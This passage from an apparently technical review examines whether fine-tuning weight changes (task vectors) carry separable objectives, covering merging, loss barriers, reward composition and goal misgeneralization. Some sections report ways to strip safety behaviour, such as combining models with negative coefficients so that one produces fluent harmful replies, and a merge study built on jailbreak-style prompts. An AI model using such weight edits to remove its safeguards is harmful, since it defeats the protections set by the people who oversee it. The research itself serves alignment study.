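Another way to look for separate parts is to compare the supports of task vectors, where a support is the set of weights that a task vector changes by more than some tiny threshold. In McClendon's experiment the specialists' supports overlapped by about 65%, mostly because LoRA changed the same matrices in both specialists and multiplying B by A fills in nearly every entry of a matrix. The overlap therefore shows only where LoRA allowed changes, and the specialists moved the shared weights in almost unrelated directions.

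Agents trained without LoRA, by different groups, look quite different. In *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, Yuan, Shi and colleagues compared three agents trained from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Reinforcement learning had changed 3.2% of the weights in a coding agent, 46.2% in an agent that uses software tools, and 54.3% in one that handles very long documents. Of the weights changed in each agent, the share that was unchanged in both of the others was 6.3% for the coding agent, 40.8% for the tool agent and 47.5% for the long-document agent.

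The three agents changed the same weights somewhat more often than chance would predict. If the changes had fallen on weights at random, about 25% of the coding agent's changes would have been unique to it, along with 44% of the tool agent's and 52% of the long-document agent's, and all three measured figures are lower. If each agent stored part of its skill in its own weights, the overlap would be smaller than chance predicts.

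Yuan and colleagues also added only an agent's unique changes to the base model, which improved performance in that agent's field and did almost no harm in the others. Shrinking the changes to a third of their size, as plain averaging of three models would, lost much of the improvement. These results are better evidence than the counts because they concern behaviour. But for two of the agents, the unique part contains nearly half of all the changes, and an arbitrary half might have worked as well. Comparing the unique part with a random selection of the same size would settle whether it would. When Kim and colleagues split CLIP's task vectors by how consistently each weight moved, even the inconsistent part retained a good deal of the effect.

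### Leaving the space that task vectors span

A merge of n task vectors has the form θ0 + α1τ1 + … + αnτn. Merging nine vectors can therefore change the network in only nine independent directions, out of roughly 100 million in a small CLIP model. In *A Broader Look at Model Merging*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked whether the best combined model lies within this space.

They merged nine CLIP models fine-tuned for different tasks, then trained the merged model by ordinary gradient descent on a held-back tenth of the original training data. They split the resulting change in weights into a part inside the task-vector space and a part at right angles to it. In ViT-B/32, the whole change raised average accuracy by 17.7 percentage points for task arithmetic, and by 9 to 20 points across four merging methods. The part inside the task-vector space, applied alone, changed accuracy by less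 than a tenth of a point.

The number of dimensions explains much of this. An arbitrary change to 100 million weights would lie almost entirely outside any nine-dimensional space, and the part outside would typically be about 3,000 times as long as the part inside. For task arithmetic, the outside part was only 11 times as long, so gradient descent moved along the task vectors far more than expected by chance, but that movement didn't help.

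These results suggest that a combined model needs more than the nine task vectors can supply, even in the right amounts. If each vector were a complete and self-contained part, together they should supply nearly everything. The missing directions probably include corrections for interference, like the one that joint training made to tasks A and C after its first step. They may also reflect the extra training data. On the image tasks, gradient descent from the base model with the same held-back data did better than most of the merges. Starting from a merged model did better still, so the task vectors contributed something.

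Yang and colleagues found exceptions when data were very scarce. With two tasks and only a few examples, gradient descent overfitted, and choosing coefficients worked better. In another experiment, they added one extra direction to the task-vector space and sampled weights at random from the larger space. For ViT-B/32, the best samples averaged 68.8% accuracy, compared with 65.1% for the best point they had found in the original space. For a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the extra direction gave no gain.

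### Models that learned different rules from the same data

So far the comparisons have been between models trained on different tasks. Goal misgeneralization, as in CoinRun, involves something harder to detect: networks that do equally well on the training data but follow different rules elsewhere. One way to compare two such networks is to move gradually from one set of weights to the other and watch the loss. The barrier between weights θ1 and θ2 is the largest value, for α between 0 and 1, of

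L(αθ1 + (1 − α)θ2) − [αL(θ1) + (1 − α)L(θ2)]

The loss barrier between two models is how far the loss, measured along the straight path between their weights, rises above a straight line between the two models' own losses. Two good models are linearly connected, or have linear mode connectivity, if the barrier is close to zero. For two models fine-tuned from one base θ0, the halfway point is θ0 + ½τ1 + ½τ2, so a high barrier there means that averaging their task vectors, τ1 and τ2, fails.

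Two models that follow different rules don't always have a barrier between them. Suppose the two-weight model sees only the input (1, 1), with target 2, much as CoinRun's agents always saw the coin and the wall together. Weights of (2, 0) and (0, 2) both fit perfectly, although each relies on a different input. The weights halfway between them, (1, 1), also give an output of 2. A network that responds linearly to weight changes can't have a barrier under a convex loss, such as squared error or the cross-entropy used for classifiers. Its output at the halfway point is the average of the two models' outputs, and under a convex loss, the loss of an average never exceeds the average of the losses. A barrier under such a loss therefore proves that the linear approximation fails somewhere between the two models.

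Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found barriers of this kind among 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google. Each copy was fine-tuned on the MNLI dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of their training examples and the random starting weights of the final layer. A model can do well on MNLI by looking for shared words, but it will then wrongly accept that "the dog was scared by the cat" follows from "the dog scared the cat". The diagnostic test HANS consists of such misleading pairs.

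The models fell into two groups. Loss on ordinary MNLI examples stayed low along the straight line between the weights of most pairs from the same group, but rose between models from different groups. The larger group averaged 84.4% accuracy on MNLI, and the smaller group, with 12 models, averaged 83.9%. On HANS examples where word overlap suggests the wrong answer, the larger group averaged 30.1% and the smaller group 9.6%. The smaller group treated a sentence much like an unordered bag of words. The larger group took more account of grammar but still did worse than guessing, so neither group had learned the intended rule.

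These barriers count against both readings of task arithmetic. They rule out a linear response between models that came from the same base and the same data, and they make it hard to see the rule as a replaceable part. Both rules give mostly correct answers on MNLI. If the two groups of models had the same language skills and differed only in a component that selected the rule, one might expect a blend of their weights to keep working on ordinary examples, but the blend lost accuracy on MNLI. Juneja and colleagues suggest this may be why averaging weights often fails for text classifiers when it works for images.

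The groups were also fairly stable. In a similar experiment on recognising duplicate questions, models near the boundary sometimes moved to the larger group as training continued, but models deep inside either group became more firmly part of it. If objectives behave the same way, the best time to influence which one a network acquires would be early in fine-tuning.

The link between barriers and rules is weaker in some of the other results. For duplicate questions, the two groups' scores on the diagnostic test differed only slightly (43.6% and 42.4%), and scores on ordinary examples distinguished the groups more clearly, so the barriers may have reflected the models' general quality more than their choice of rule. The distance between two models' weights also predicted their behaviour on the diagnostic tests well. The groups mostly disappeared when Juneja and colleagues trained the final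 layer before the rest of the network, or used RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but longer pre-training. RoBERTa also did much better on the trap examples.

### Fine-tuning that leaves the old rule in place

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) deliberately planted a shortcut in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, whereas Juneja and colleagues sorted models by rules that had arisen by chance. They added a small box to CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles and set its position according to the correct label, so a network could classify the image from the box alone. They then compared networks trained with and without the box. Loss rose along the straight line between the two kinds of network, even after the researchers matched the networks' internal units, but they could find curved paths along which loss stayed low.

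They conjecture that if matching can't remove the barrier between two models, the models must rely on different features. They show this for a simple network with one hidden layer and support it with experiments on larger networks. They don't claim the converse, since models that rely on different features can be linearly connected, as in the two-weight example.

Their fine-tuning experiment bears more directly on what a task vector contains. They trained networks on data in which 60% of the photographs had the box, then fine-tuned them on 2,500 photographs without it. They also tried their own method, connectivity-based fine-tuning, which creates a barrier by raising the loss on boxed photographs to about 1 at points between the old and new weights. The method also pushes the network to represent photographs with and without the box in the same way.

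| Test photographs | Accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy after connectivity-based fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the position for the correct label | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Box in the position for the label, photograph replaced | 83.4% | 8.75% |

Ordinary fine-tuning appears to have worked on photographs without a box, but the network still relied on the box whenever there was one, even if it didn't match what the photograph showed. With small or medium learning rates, the fine-tuned network generally stayed linearly connected to the original one and kept the shortcut. A large learning rate produced a barrier and removed the reliance on the box, though Lubana and colleagues warn that this is likely to damage what the network learned in pre-training. Their own method removed the shortcut almost completely on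 this dataset, but was less successful on a harder one with 100 categories. When 90% of the training photographs in the harder dataset had the box, moving it at random still reduced accuracy from 72.9% to 23.2%.

The same could happen with the imagined coin vector. If someone fine-tuned the CoinRun agent on levels that had coins but no end wall, the agent might learn to collect coins and still run past them whenever a wall was present. Adding the resulting task vector would then give the agent a new response to levels without walls but leave the old objective in place. Training on levels with both a wall and a scattered coin would be more informative, because the two objectives call for different moves in those levels. Li and colleagues' coloured digits were closer to this second case, and the edit does seem to have shifted the network from colour to shape.

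### Barriers in newer language models

Barriers have become harder to interpret since these two studies. A barrier can separate two sets of weights that compute the same function. For example, a network that computes w1w2x gives the same output with weights (1, 1) as with (−1, −1), but outputs zero halfway between them. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) identifies symmetries in transformers that go beyond reordering their units, and reports that accounting for them can shrink or eliminate barriers. Accounting for symmetries matters most when models are trained independently. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that models that branch from a common early checkpoint can often be linearly connected without realignment. The BERT copies shared a base, and when Juneja and colleagues tried to realign them, the algorithm found nothing to reorder.

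Low loss along a path also doesn't guarantee constant behaviour. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) joins language models trained with two different optimisers, AdamW and Muon, by a path of several straight segments. On text like the training data, the loss along the path stayed close to a simple blend of the endpoints' losses. On other kinds of text, models on part of the path generalised better than that blend would predict.

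Models that behave very differently don't always have a barrier between them either. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) blends the weights of an "Instruct" language model with those of a "Thinking" version, and attributes the blends' success to linear mode connectivity. These two models probably differ much more in everyday use than the BERT copies did.

Model size may be part of the explanation. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that as language models grow, they become able to tolerate random weight changes up to a certain size without losing performance. It conjectures that ordinary fine-tuning within this range also preserves existing capabilities, and supports this with experiments and a mathematical bound. If so, a large model should still do well on a control task after a small edit, whatever the edit contains.

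None of these newer studies sorts language models by the rule they learned and looks for barriers between the groups. So the question Juneja and colleagues raised with BERT is still open for current models, and RoBERTa's results are a reason not to assume that they will behave like BERT.

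## Combining models trained on different rewards

McClendon merged two agents trained on different tasks, and most of the other comparisons so far also involved different training data. Reinforcement learning allows a cleaner experiment, in which researchers train several copies of one model on the same prompts with different rewards, then combine the trained copies. If task vectors ever carry separate objectives, they should do so in this setting.

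### Rewarded soups

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, wanted users to be able to choose between competing goals after training. Some people want an assistant to be more helpful and others want it to be more cautious, and training a new model for every preferred balance is expensive. The method trains one specialist per reward, all from the same starting weights, and averages the specialists' weights:

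θ = λ1θ1 + λ2θ2 + … + λnθn

The coefficients are never negative and add up to 1, so this is the same as adding the specialists' task vectors to θ0 with those coefficients. The method relies on a working hypothesis about every reward R_k:

R_k(λ1θ1 + … + λnθn) ≥ λ1R_k(θ1) + … + λnR_k(θn)

The averaged model should score at least as well on each reward as the weighted average of the specialists' scores. This is linear mode connectivity restated for rewards. Rame and colleagues also proposed the stronger hypothesis that no model from the same kind of training could beat an averaged model on one reward without doing worse on another. They tested this by comparing the averaged models with models trained directly on a mixture of the rewards.

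Their language experiments used LLaMA-7B, a 2023 Meta model that newer ones have long since overtaken. Reward models, which are networks trained to predict human judgements, scored the outputs. For summaries of news articles, one reward model gave higher scores for completeness and the other for factual accuracy. Averaging the two specialists in different proportions produced a smooth curve of trade-offs that was better than the straight line between them, as the first hypothesis requires. Rame and colleagues compared this curve with the one from mixed-reward training by measuring the area between each curve and an ideal point, so a smaller area is better. On news, the area was 0.367 for averaging and 0.340 for mixed-reward training. On Reddit posts, the figures were 1.176 and 1.186 respectively. Averaging also kept working on news when they trained for twice as long.

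Some of these rewards were hardly different objectives. In the experiments on technical questions, film reviews and an assistant's replies, the reward models all scored replies on whether they were good answers, and differed mainly in their architecture and training. The news summaries are a better test, but one published example suggests that averaging may partly have adjusted the amount of detail, since a model can avoid false statements by including less. For an article about vigilante mobs in Malawi, the completeness specialist's summary covered the killings and the response of the United Nations and the US embassy, while the accuracy specialist's summary covered only the panic and death the violence had caused.

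Averaging fell short of mixed-reward training in several other experiments. A simulated humanoid trained to walk with an equal mixture of a risky and a cautious reward did slightly better than any average of the two specialists. In image captioning, mixed-reward training did better when one of the two rewards was METEOR, a caption-quality measure that conflicted with the others. For a different pair of captioning rewards, averaging the specialists with a model trained on the mixture gave better trade-offs than averaging the specialists alone, so that model had learned something the specialists' weights lacked. Averaging beat mixed-reward training for image generation with two similar aesthetic rewards, but results got worse when Rame and colleagues added a reward that conflicted with image quality. They acknowledge that averaging is likely to do less well when rewards are fully opposed.

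They also derive a bound on the shortfall for a simplified case, in which each reward falls off quadratically as the weights move away from that specialist's best values. Suppose a user weights two rewards equally, and each specialist scores D points lower than the other on the other's reward. If the two rewards have the same curvature in every direction, some average of the specialists is optimal. If the curvatures differ by up to a factor of M, the best average falls short by at most

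D(M − 1)² / 4(M + 1)²

That is about 3% of D when M is 2 and 17% when M is 10. The same coefficient applies to every weight in the network, although the best compromise is closer to one specialist for some weights and closer to the other for the rest.

*LEMUR* (2026) shows that averaging can fail even when the rewards nearly agree. It trained two controllers for a simulated running cheetah. Two scripted teachers scored the cheetah's movement on the same two criteria, one weighting them 60 to 40 and the other 40 to 60. Although the controllers started from the same weights, no average of them gave an adequate compromise. The teachers' scoring was so similar that conflict between their objectives is an unlikely cause. The result more closely resembles the failure of addition in CLIP-style networks without pre-training, where a shared starting point also wasn't enough.

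### Why summed rewards mean summed log-ratios

There is an exact rule for combining rewards, but it concerns the model's output probabilities rather than its weights. Developers usually train language models to earn reward without moving too far from the model they started with. Write π(y|x) for the probability that a model gives reply y to prompt x, and π_ref for the starting model. Training then aims to maximise

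J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the model's replies. KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log(π/π_ref) over those replies, which grows as the model moves away from its starting point, and β sets the size of the penalty. To find the best possible model, define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. Taking logarithms and substituting for r in J gives

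J(π) = E[β log Z(x)] − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the optimum. Rearranging its definition gives

log π*(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) = r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

The left side is the log-ratio, which measures how much more or less likely training has made a reply. It equals the reward divided by β, plus a constant for each prompt. So if the reward is r1 + r2, the optimal log-ratio is the sum of the optimal log-ratios for r1 and r2, again plus a constant for each prompt.

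For example, suppose β = 1 and the starting model gives the three possible replies to a prompt probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Reward 1 adds ln 2 to the score of the second reply, and reward 2 adds ln 3 to the score of the third. Training on both rewards together multiplies 0.3 by 2 and 0.2 by 3, giving 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6. Dividing these by their sum, 1.7, gives the final probabilities.

| | Starting model | Reward 1 only | Reward 2 only | Both rewards |
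|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reply | 0.500 | 0.385 | 0.357 | 0.294 |
| Second reply | 0.300 | 0.462 | 0.214 | 0.353 |
| Third reply | 0.200 | 0.154 | 0.429 | 0.353 |

Combining the separately trained models gives the same result. Training on reward 1 multiplies the starting model's three weights by 1, 2 and 1, and training on reward 2 multiplies them by 1, 1 and 3. Adding the log-ratios multiplies these factors together to give 1, 2 and 3, so the combined weights are again 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6. The separate models also divide their weights by 1.3 and 1.4 to make the probabilities add up to 1, but this affects all three replies equally and cancels in the final division.

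This calculation doesn't depend on how a model arrives at its probabilities. The rule would hold for a three-entry lookup table and for a system that searches for the reply that best serves some goal. Successful composition therefore can't show whether a network has an internal objective.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to derive a reward from a model. Any model is optimal for the reward β(log π − log π_ref), including one fine-tuned on recipes or one with damaged weights. This implicit reward is a behavioural objective in the same loose sense as the bottle cap's, because it redescribes how the model's behaviour changed, and any change can be described this way.

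### What adding weights assumes

Adding two task vectors gives the combined model only if it also adds their log-ratios:

log π(y|x; θ0 + τ1 + τ2) − log π(y|x; θ0) ≈ log-ratio 1 + log-ratio 2

up to a constant for each prompt. The first-order Taylor expansion implies this when the vectors are short enough. Rewarded soups would then work because rewards add in log-probabilities and log-probabilities respond almost linearly to small weight changes, with no need for either reward to have its own part of the network. Rame and colleagues make a similar argument, showing that averaging weights approximates averaging predictions with an error that grows with the squared distance between the specialists. When they tried averaging predictions for image captions, it worked better than averaging weights, though it requires running both networks.

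Weight disentanglement can't be the missing assumption here, because it requires each vector to change the model's behavior only on its own inputs, and these specialists were all trained on the same prompts. In *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition*, Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026) describe a case where the outputs are separate instead. If the models are linear and each differs from the base model only in its own output coordinates, adding weights preserves each specialist's changes exactly. For nonlinear networks, they use Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' condition that the inputs be separate.

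Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) show in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* that averaging models' weights can give a different result from averaging the scores from which they compute probabilities. The two are the same if training changes only a final linear layer. In an attention layer, which lets the model draw on earlier words, the output depends on the product of two weight matrices. Reversing the sign of both matrices in one model leaves its output unchanged but can spoil an average, as in the network that computes w1w2x. Fine-tuning from a shared model makes this unlikely, but Shi and colleagues also prove more generally that the best model for a mixture of rewards need not be any weighted average of the specialists' weights.

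They compared the two methods on versions of Llama-2-7B trained separately for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. When all three goals counted equally, combining the models' predictions for each word earned 12.8% more reward overall than averaging their weights. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) still uses weight averaging as a convenient heuristic, but points out that the result isn't guaranteed to behave like a model trained on the desired mixture.

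Shi and colleagues also tried negative coefficients, which resemble negation. They trained one version of a 7-billion-parameter model to give better answers and another to give safer ones, then combined the two with coefficients of 5 and −4 to reward good answers and penalise safe ones. Combining predictions gave a helpfulness score of 7.49, close to the first model's 7.28, and lowered the harmlessness score from −8.26 to −14.88. In their example, combining predictions produced a fluent, harmful reply, while combining weights with the same coefficients produced a single word over and over.

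Shi and colleagues conclude that a model trained towards a reward also learns what the opposite reward would favour. The log-ratio rule makes this less surprising, because reversing a log-ratio favours whatever training made less likely. The reversal does not require any part of the network to represent safety or harm. The failure in weight space suggests that coefficients this large take the network well outside the range where its response is close to linear.

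Combining predictions can work even for models trained without a reward. Kumar and colleagues added the log-ratios of two fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, one specialised in maths and the other in code. On HumanEval+, a programming test, the combination scored 30.5%, compared with 24.4% for the coding specialist. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it scored 41.2%, compared with 50.2% for the maths specialist and 3.2% for the base model. These are plainly capabilities, and they combine by the same rule as rewards. (With more than two specialists, the quality of the text fell sharply, partly because the combination handled the ends of replies badly.)

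### Extrapolating from a loose reward to a strict one

In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters to solve competitive programming problems, changing one feature of the reward and keeping the rest of the training fixed. The strictest reward required a program to pass every test. Looser rewards counted only tests with inputs below a certain size, so a slow, brute-force program could earn full reward. Within each setting, all models of the same size started from the same weights and trained on the same problems.

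On hard problems, models trained with stricter rewards ran out of time or memory less often but gave more wrong answers, and the total number of solved problems stayed about the same. Averaging the strictest and loosest models' weights reproduced the trade-offs of the models in between. Zheng and colleagues then went beyond the two endpoints. For example, they doubled the strict model's weights and subtracted the loose model's:

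θ_new = 2θ_strict − θ_loose

On problems both models solved, the new model's programs ran 1.14 times as fast as the strict model's on average. When the strict model's program took more than a second, the new model's was faster 71% of the time. An AI judge attributed about half of the larger improvements to better algorithms or data structures. The 32-billion-parameter model with access to tools solved nearly the same number of problems until it was extrapolated past either endpoint by more than half the distance between them. Much further out, it increasingly reached its output limit without producing a valid answer.

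This edit looks more like a change of aim than subtracting toxic text does, because it suppresses a way of exploiting a bad reward, works on a benchmark separate from the training problems, and changes which algorithms the model chooses. But it also changed the model's capability. The total number of hard problems solved stayed steady, but which ones the model could solve varied widely with the coefficient. It solved 24.4% of them at every coefficient, 47.2% at only some, and 28.5% at none.

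The log-ratio rule also predicts the increase in wrong answers. If it held exactly here, the new model would be optimal for the reward 2r_strict − r_loose. A program that passes every test would score 2 − 1 = 1, one that passes only the small tests would score 0 − 1 = −1, and one that fails the small tests would score 0. A wrong program would therefore score higher than a correct but slow one. Neither original reward ranks them this way. The ranking results from subtracting r_loose, so the vector is poorly described as an efficiency component that one can turn up freely.

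Zheng and colleagues found the same pattern in models that only reasoned, models that used tools, and agents working in a terminal, but they trained a separate pair of models for each setting. Adding the vector from one setting to a model from another would better test whether the vector produces the same aim in different settings.

### Twenty rewards and fewer changes in behaviour

Training models on many different rewards can show whether each reward produces its own kind of change. In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) trained 20 copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, each with a different programmatic reward. The rewards were simple functions of the text, such as vocabulary diversity, average word length, formality, or how often a reply addresses the reader as "you". All the copies were trained on the same conversational prompts with a KL penalty.

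PoEM predicts what reinforcement learning would do with a new reward by adding the existing models' log-ratios, each multiplied by a coefficient. To find the coefficients, Hamidieh and colleagues score a few replies per prompt and fit the new reward as a weighted sum of either the old rewards or the old log-ratios. They then combine the models' predictions one word at a time. This approximates the exact rule, which applies to whole replies, but in a few test cases, correcting for the difference hardly changed the reward.

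Hamidieh and colleagues checked PoEM's predictions against models trained on 32 mixtures of between 2 and 16 of the rewards. An error of 0 means PoEM achieved the same gain in reward as training did, and an error of 1 means it was as far off as the starting model. The median error was 0.19 when PoEM used the true mixing coefficients and 0.28 when it estimated them. For nine of the mixtures, they repeated the training with the prompts in a different order. The repeat runs had a median error of 0.12, the same as PoEM's on those nine mixtures, though they had a smaller error than PoEM on six of them.

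Using the model for the most heavily weighted reward gave about as small an error across the 32 mixtures as PoEM did, so the reward scores alone are weak evidence that composition works. The full probabilities are stronger evidence. On all 32 mixtures, PoEM's probabilities were closer than the starting model's to those of the trained model, with a median KL distance about a quarter as large. In a separate experiment on competition maths, with rewards for correct answers and for short ones, PoEM came within 1.3 percentage points of the trained models' accuracy and 15 tokens of their average length. The best single specialist could be off by 10 points or 88 tokens.

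These figures depend on a correction to the theory. The training algorithm rescales each reward, so a model trained on a mixture of rewards moves about as far from the starting model as one trained on a single reward. A weighted average of log-ratios is smaller because the log-ratios are nearly unrelated and partly cancel, so PoEM has to scale the average up.

Predicting the model for a reward that isn't a mixture of the old ones is harder. Hamidieh and colleagues calculated a coverage score, the share of the variation in the new reward that the existing log-ratios can explain on replies left out of the fit. They then removed each of the 20 models in turn and predicted it from the rest. For the nine rewards with coverage above 0.3, PoEM achieved a median of 55% of the real gain, compared with 22% for the other 11. All nine predictions were closer to the trained model than the starting model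 was, but only 5 of the other 11 were.

The coverage score has limits. When the researchers trained models on the same 20 rewards offline, from fixed pairs of preferred and rejected replies, only three of nine covered predictions were closer to the target than the starting model was. Four models trained on well-regarded reward models all had coverage below 0.12, yet PoEM recovered 56% to 83% of their gains. The score can also miss a rare, high-reward trick that doesn't appear in the replies used to calculate coverage.

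In the result most relevant to separable objectives, Hamidieh and colleagues found that the 20 models' weight changes were nearly at right angles to one another, and that the models' log-ratios had about half the effective rank of the rewards that had produced them. Effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions in which the log-ratios or rewards vary. Twenty equally large and unrelated changes would have an effective rank of 20, and twenty copies of one change would have a rank of 1.

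Training on different rewards produced nearly perpendicular weight changes but overlapping changes in behaviour. If each reward had added its own objective to the network, we might expect the changes in behaviour to be at least as varied as the rewards. The two-weight model that saw only the input (1, 1) showed a simple case of this overlap, since weights of (2, 0) and (0, 2) are at right angles but gave the same output. The angle between two task vectors is therefore weak evidence of whether they carry different objectives.

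The same pattern appeared in ten models trained on a varied set of reward models. The log-ratios of nine models explained a median of 88% of the variation in the tenth's, while the nine corresponding rewards explained only 50% of the variation in the tenth reward. But the size of the gap depends on the replies examined. On replies from the trained models instead of the starting model, the effective ranks for this group were 6.09 for the log-ratios and 8.00 for the rewards. For the four well-regarded reward models, the gap appeared only on the starting model's replies.

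Hamidieh and colleagues suggest that training may move a model in certain directions whatever the reward, that the starting model may have only a few directions that are easy to amplify, or that different rewards may encourage some of the same useful behaviour. In each case, a task vector would contain more than the changes specific to its reward. The shared directions might be something like parts, as existing tendencies that training strengthens or weakens, but they are patterns in the model's replies, and the experiment doesn't locate them in the weights.

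### Moving a reasoning vector to another model

None of these experiments adds a vector to a model with a different training history, which was the third of the tests for a separable objective. Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, did this with a capability. They took two public versions of the language model Qwen2.5, one trained on GSM8K by supervised fine-tuning and the other by reinforcement learning, and subtracted the first from the second:

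v = θ_RL − θ_SFT

Zbeeb and colleagues took the difference between the weights of two fine-tuned models, intending to cancel what both had learned from the data and leave what reinforcement learning had added. They added this difference to two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct, a version of Qwen2.5 trained to follow instructions. They also tested the edited models with "Think step by step" at the start of the prompt.

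| Accuracy (%) | 1.5B: original / vector / vector and prompt | 7B: original / vector / vector and prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school maths | 45.1 / 47.7 / 50.0 | 55.3 / 58.9 / 60.3 |
| HumanEval, programming | 54.9 / 57.1 / 59.2 | 76.8 / 79.3 / 80.5 |
| SciQ, science questions | 25.6 / 27.1 / 27.2 | 39.6 / 38.1 / 41.3 |
| BigBenchHard, logic and other puzzles | 6.7 / 16.9 / 19.0 | 27.3 / 28.2 / 28.7 |

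The vector alone improved seven of the eight scores, including some on subjects outside its training data, so it did transfer something useful between models. The advantage persisted when Zbeeb and colleagues added irrelevant numbers and typing errors to the maths problems or shuffled their sentences.

However, most of the gains are small and come from single runs. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a gain of 2.2 percentage points is about four problems. The larger gains in the final columns aren't a fair measure of the vector's effect, because the original model didn't get the extra prompt. The biggest improvement, on BigBenchHard, appeared only in the smaller model. Zbeeb and colleagues observed that the vector made answers more structured and consistent in format, which could explain some of the improvement from such a low starting score.

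Subtracting the vector from the smaller model reduced its accuracy on GSM8K to 33.4%, even with the extra prompt. Zbeeb and colleagues treat the opposite effects of addition and subtraction as strong evidence that reasoning is a movable component. But local linearity would also produce opposite effects, and many kinds of damage would make a model worse at maths. With the prompt, adding the vector gave an accuracy of 47.2% at half strength, 50.0% at full strength and 48.1% at one and a half times full strength, so the benefit didn't keep growing with the coefficient. A vector of the same length from training on something other than reasoning would have been a useful comparison.

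The experiment measures how well the model solves problems, and working through a problem in steps is useful to a system whatever its aims. Even a much larger effect therefore wouldn't show whether an aim can move between models.

### The gap between the reward and the learned objective

Changing only the reward doesn't guarantee that only the objective changes. Rewarding the CoinRun agent for reaching the wall instead of the coin could have produced the same agent. The BERT copies learned different rules even though they were trained with the same data and loss.

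The log-ratio rule doesn't close this gap. It describes an ideal model that can set the probability of every reply to every prompt independently. A real network trains on a limited set of prompts, and its behaviour elsewhere depends on how it generalises. If two rewards agree throughout training but differ in some new situation, training doesn't determine which one the network follows there, and its log-ratios may match neither. Hamidieh and colleagues similarly say that PoEM combines the trained models' implicit rewards, which may differ from the rewards used in training. The CoinRun agent's implicit reward would favour moving right, so combining that agent with another would carry over the habit of moving right and not the reward for coins.

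The PoEM paper tests its method on new prompts from the same datasets as the training prompts. It doesn't test whether PoEM can predict unintended effects, which is where a misgeneralised objective would be most likely to appear.

Rame and colleagues hope that averaging can reduce the harm from badly designed rewards, and mention goal misgeneralization as a remaining risk. Averaging may help if each specialist has gone wrong in its own way. But suppose every specialist has learned the same unwanted tendency, and its task vector is a shared part s plus a part of its own, u_i. Because the coefficients add up to 1, the average is

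λ1(s + u1) + … + λn(s + un) = s + λ1u1 + … + λnun

Averaging the specialists dilutes their differences but keeps the part they share at full strength. Extrapolating from a loose reward to a strict one also preserves the shared part, because 2(s + u_strict) − (s + u_loose) = s + 2u_strict − u_loose, where s is the shared part and each u is specific to one reward. If both rewards had taught CoinRun agents to run to the right, neither method would remove that tendency.

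## Weight changes that carry refusal, personality and misalignment

Zbeeb and colleagues' vector improved a capability. Refusing dangerous requests, being agreeable and giving reckless advice are closer to objectives. They are dispositions, tendencies that can show up in answers on almost any subject. A task vector that changed a disposition and little else would be better evidence for separable objectives than the toxic vector, which seems to have mostly encoded a kind of text.

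### Merging a model that refuses with one that classifies

Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small Google model. One copy learned to label prompts with one of four levels of harm, using medical prompts from CARES. The other learned from WildJailbreak to refuse harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. The researchers used four methods to merge the copies, weighting them equally. Linear merging is plain averaging, and SLERP averages along an arc. DARE randomly deletes many entries of each task vector and enlarges the rest to compensate, and DARE-TIES does the same and then applies TIES.

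| Model | Harm level correct | Disguised attacks refused | Benign prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Classifier | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refuser | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Linear merge | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP merge | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES merge | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES merge | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

Refusal survived every merge, while most of the classification ability disappeared. The two task vectors were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of 0.011, so they did not change the weights in opposite directions overall. Choudhary and colleagues attribute the imbalance to length. In every transformer block, the refusal vector was 4 to 5 times as long as the classification vector, probably in part because the refusal dataset was about 29 times larger. TIES favours large changes, and when the vectors disagreed on whether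 a weight should increase or decrease, it followed the refusal vector 73.5% of the time. Linear merging has no such rule, but even half of the refusal vector was longer than the whole classification vector.

To test this explanation, Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refuser on 9,000 examples, the same number as the classifier. The linear merge then refused only 58.8% of attacks, but its classification accuracy was still 10.5%. DARE-TIES reversed the imbalance, with 20.0% accuracy and 29.2% of attacks refused. Vector length therefore matters for some methods but doesn't explain the whole loss. They did not rescale the original vectors to equal length, which would be a more direct test. It would also help to know how well the classification vector works alone at half strength, because an equal merge halves it whatever the other vector contains.

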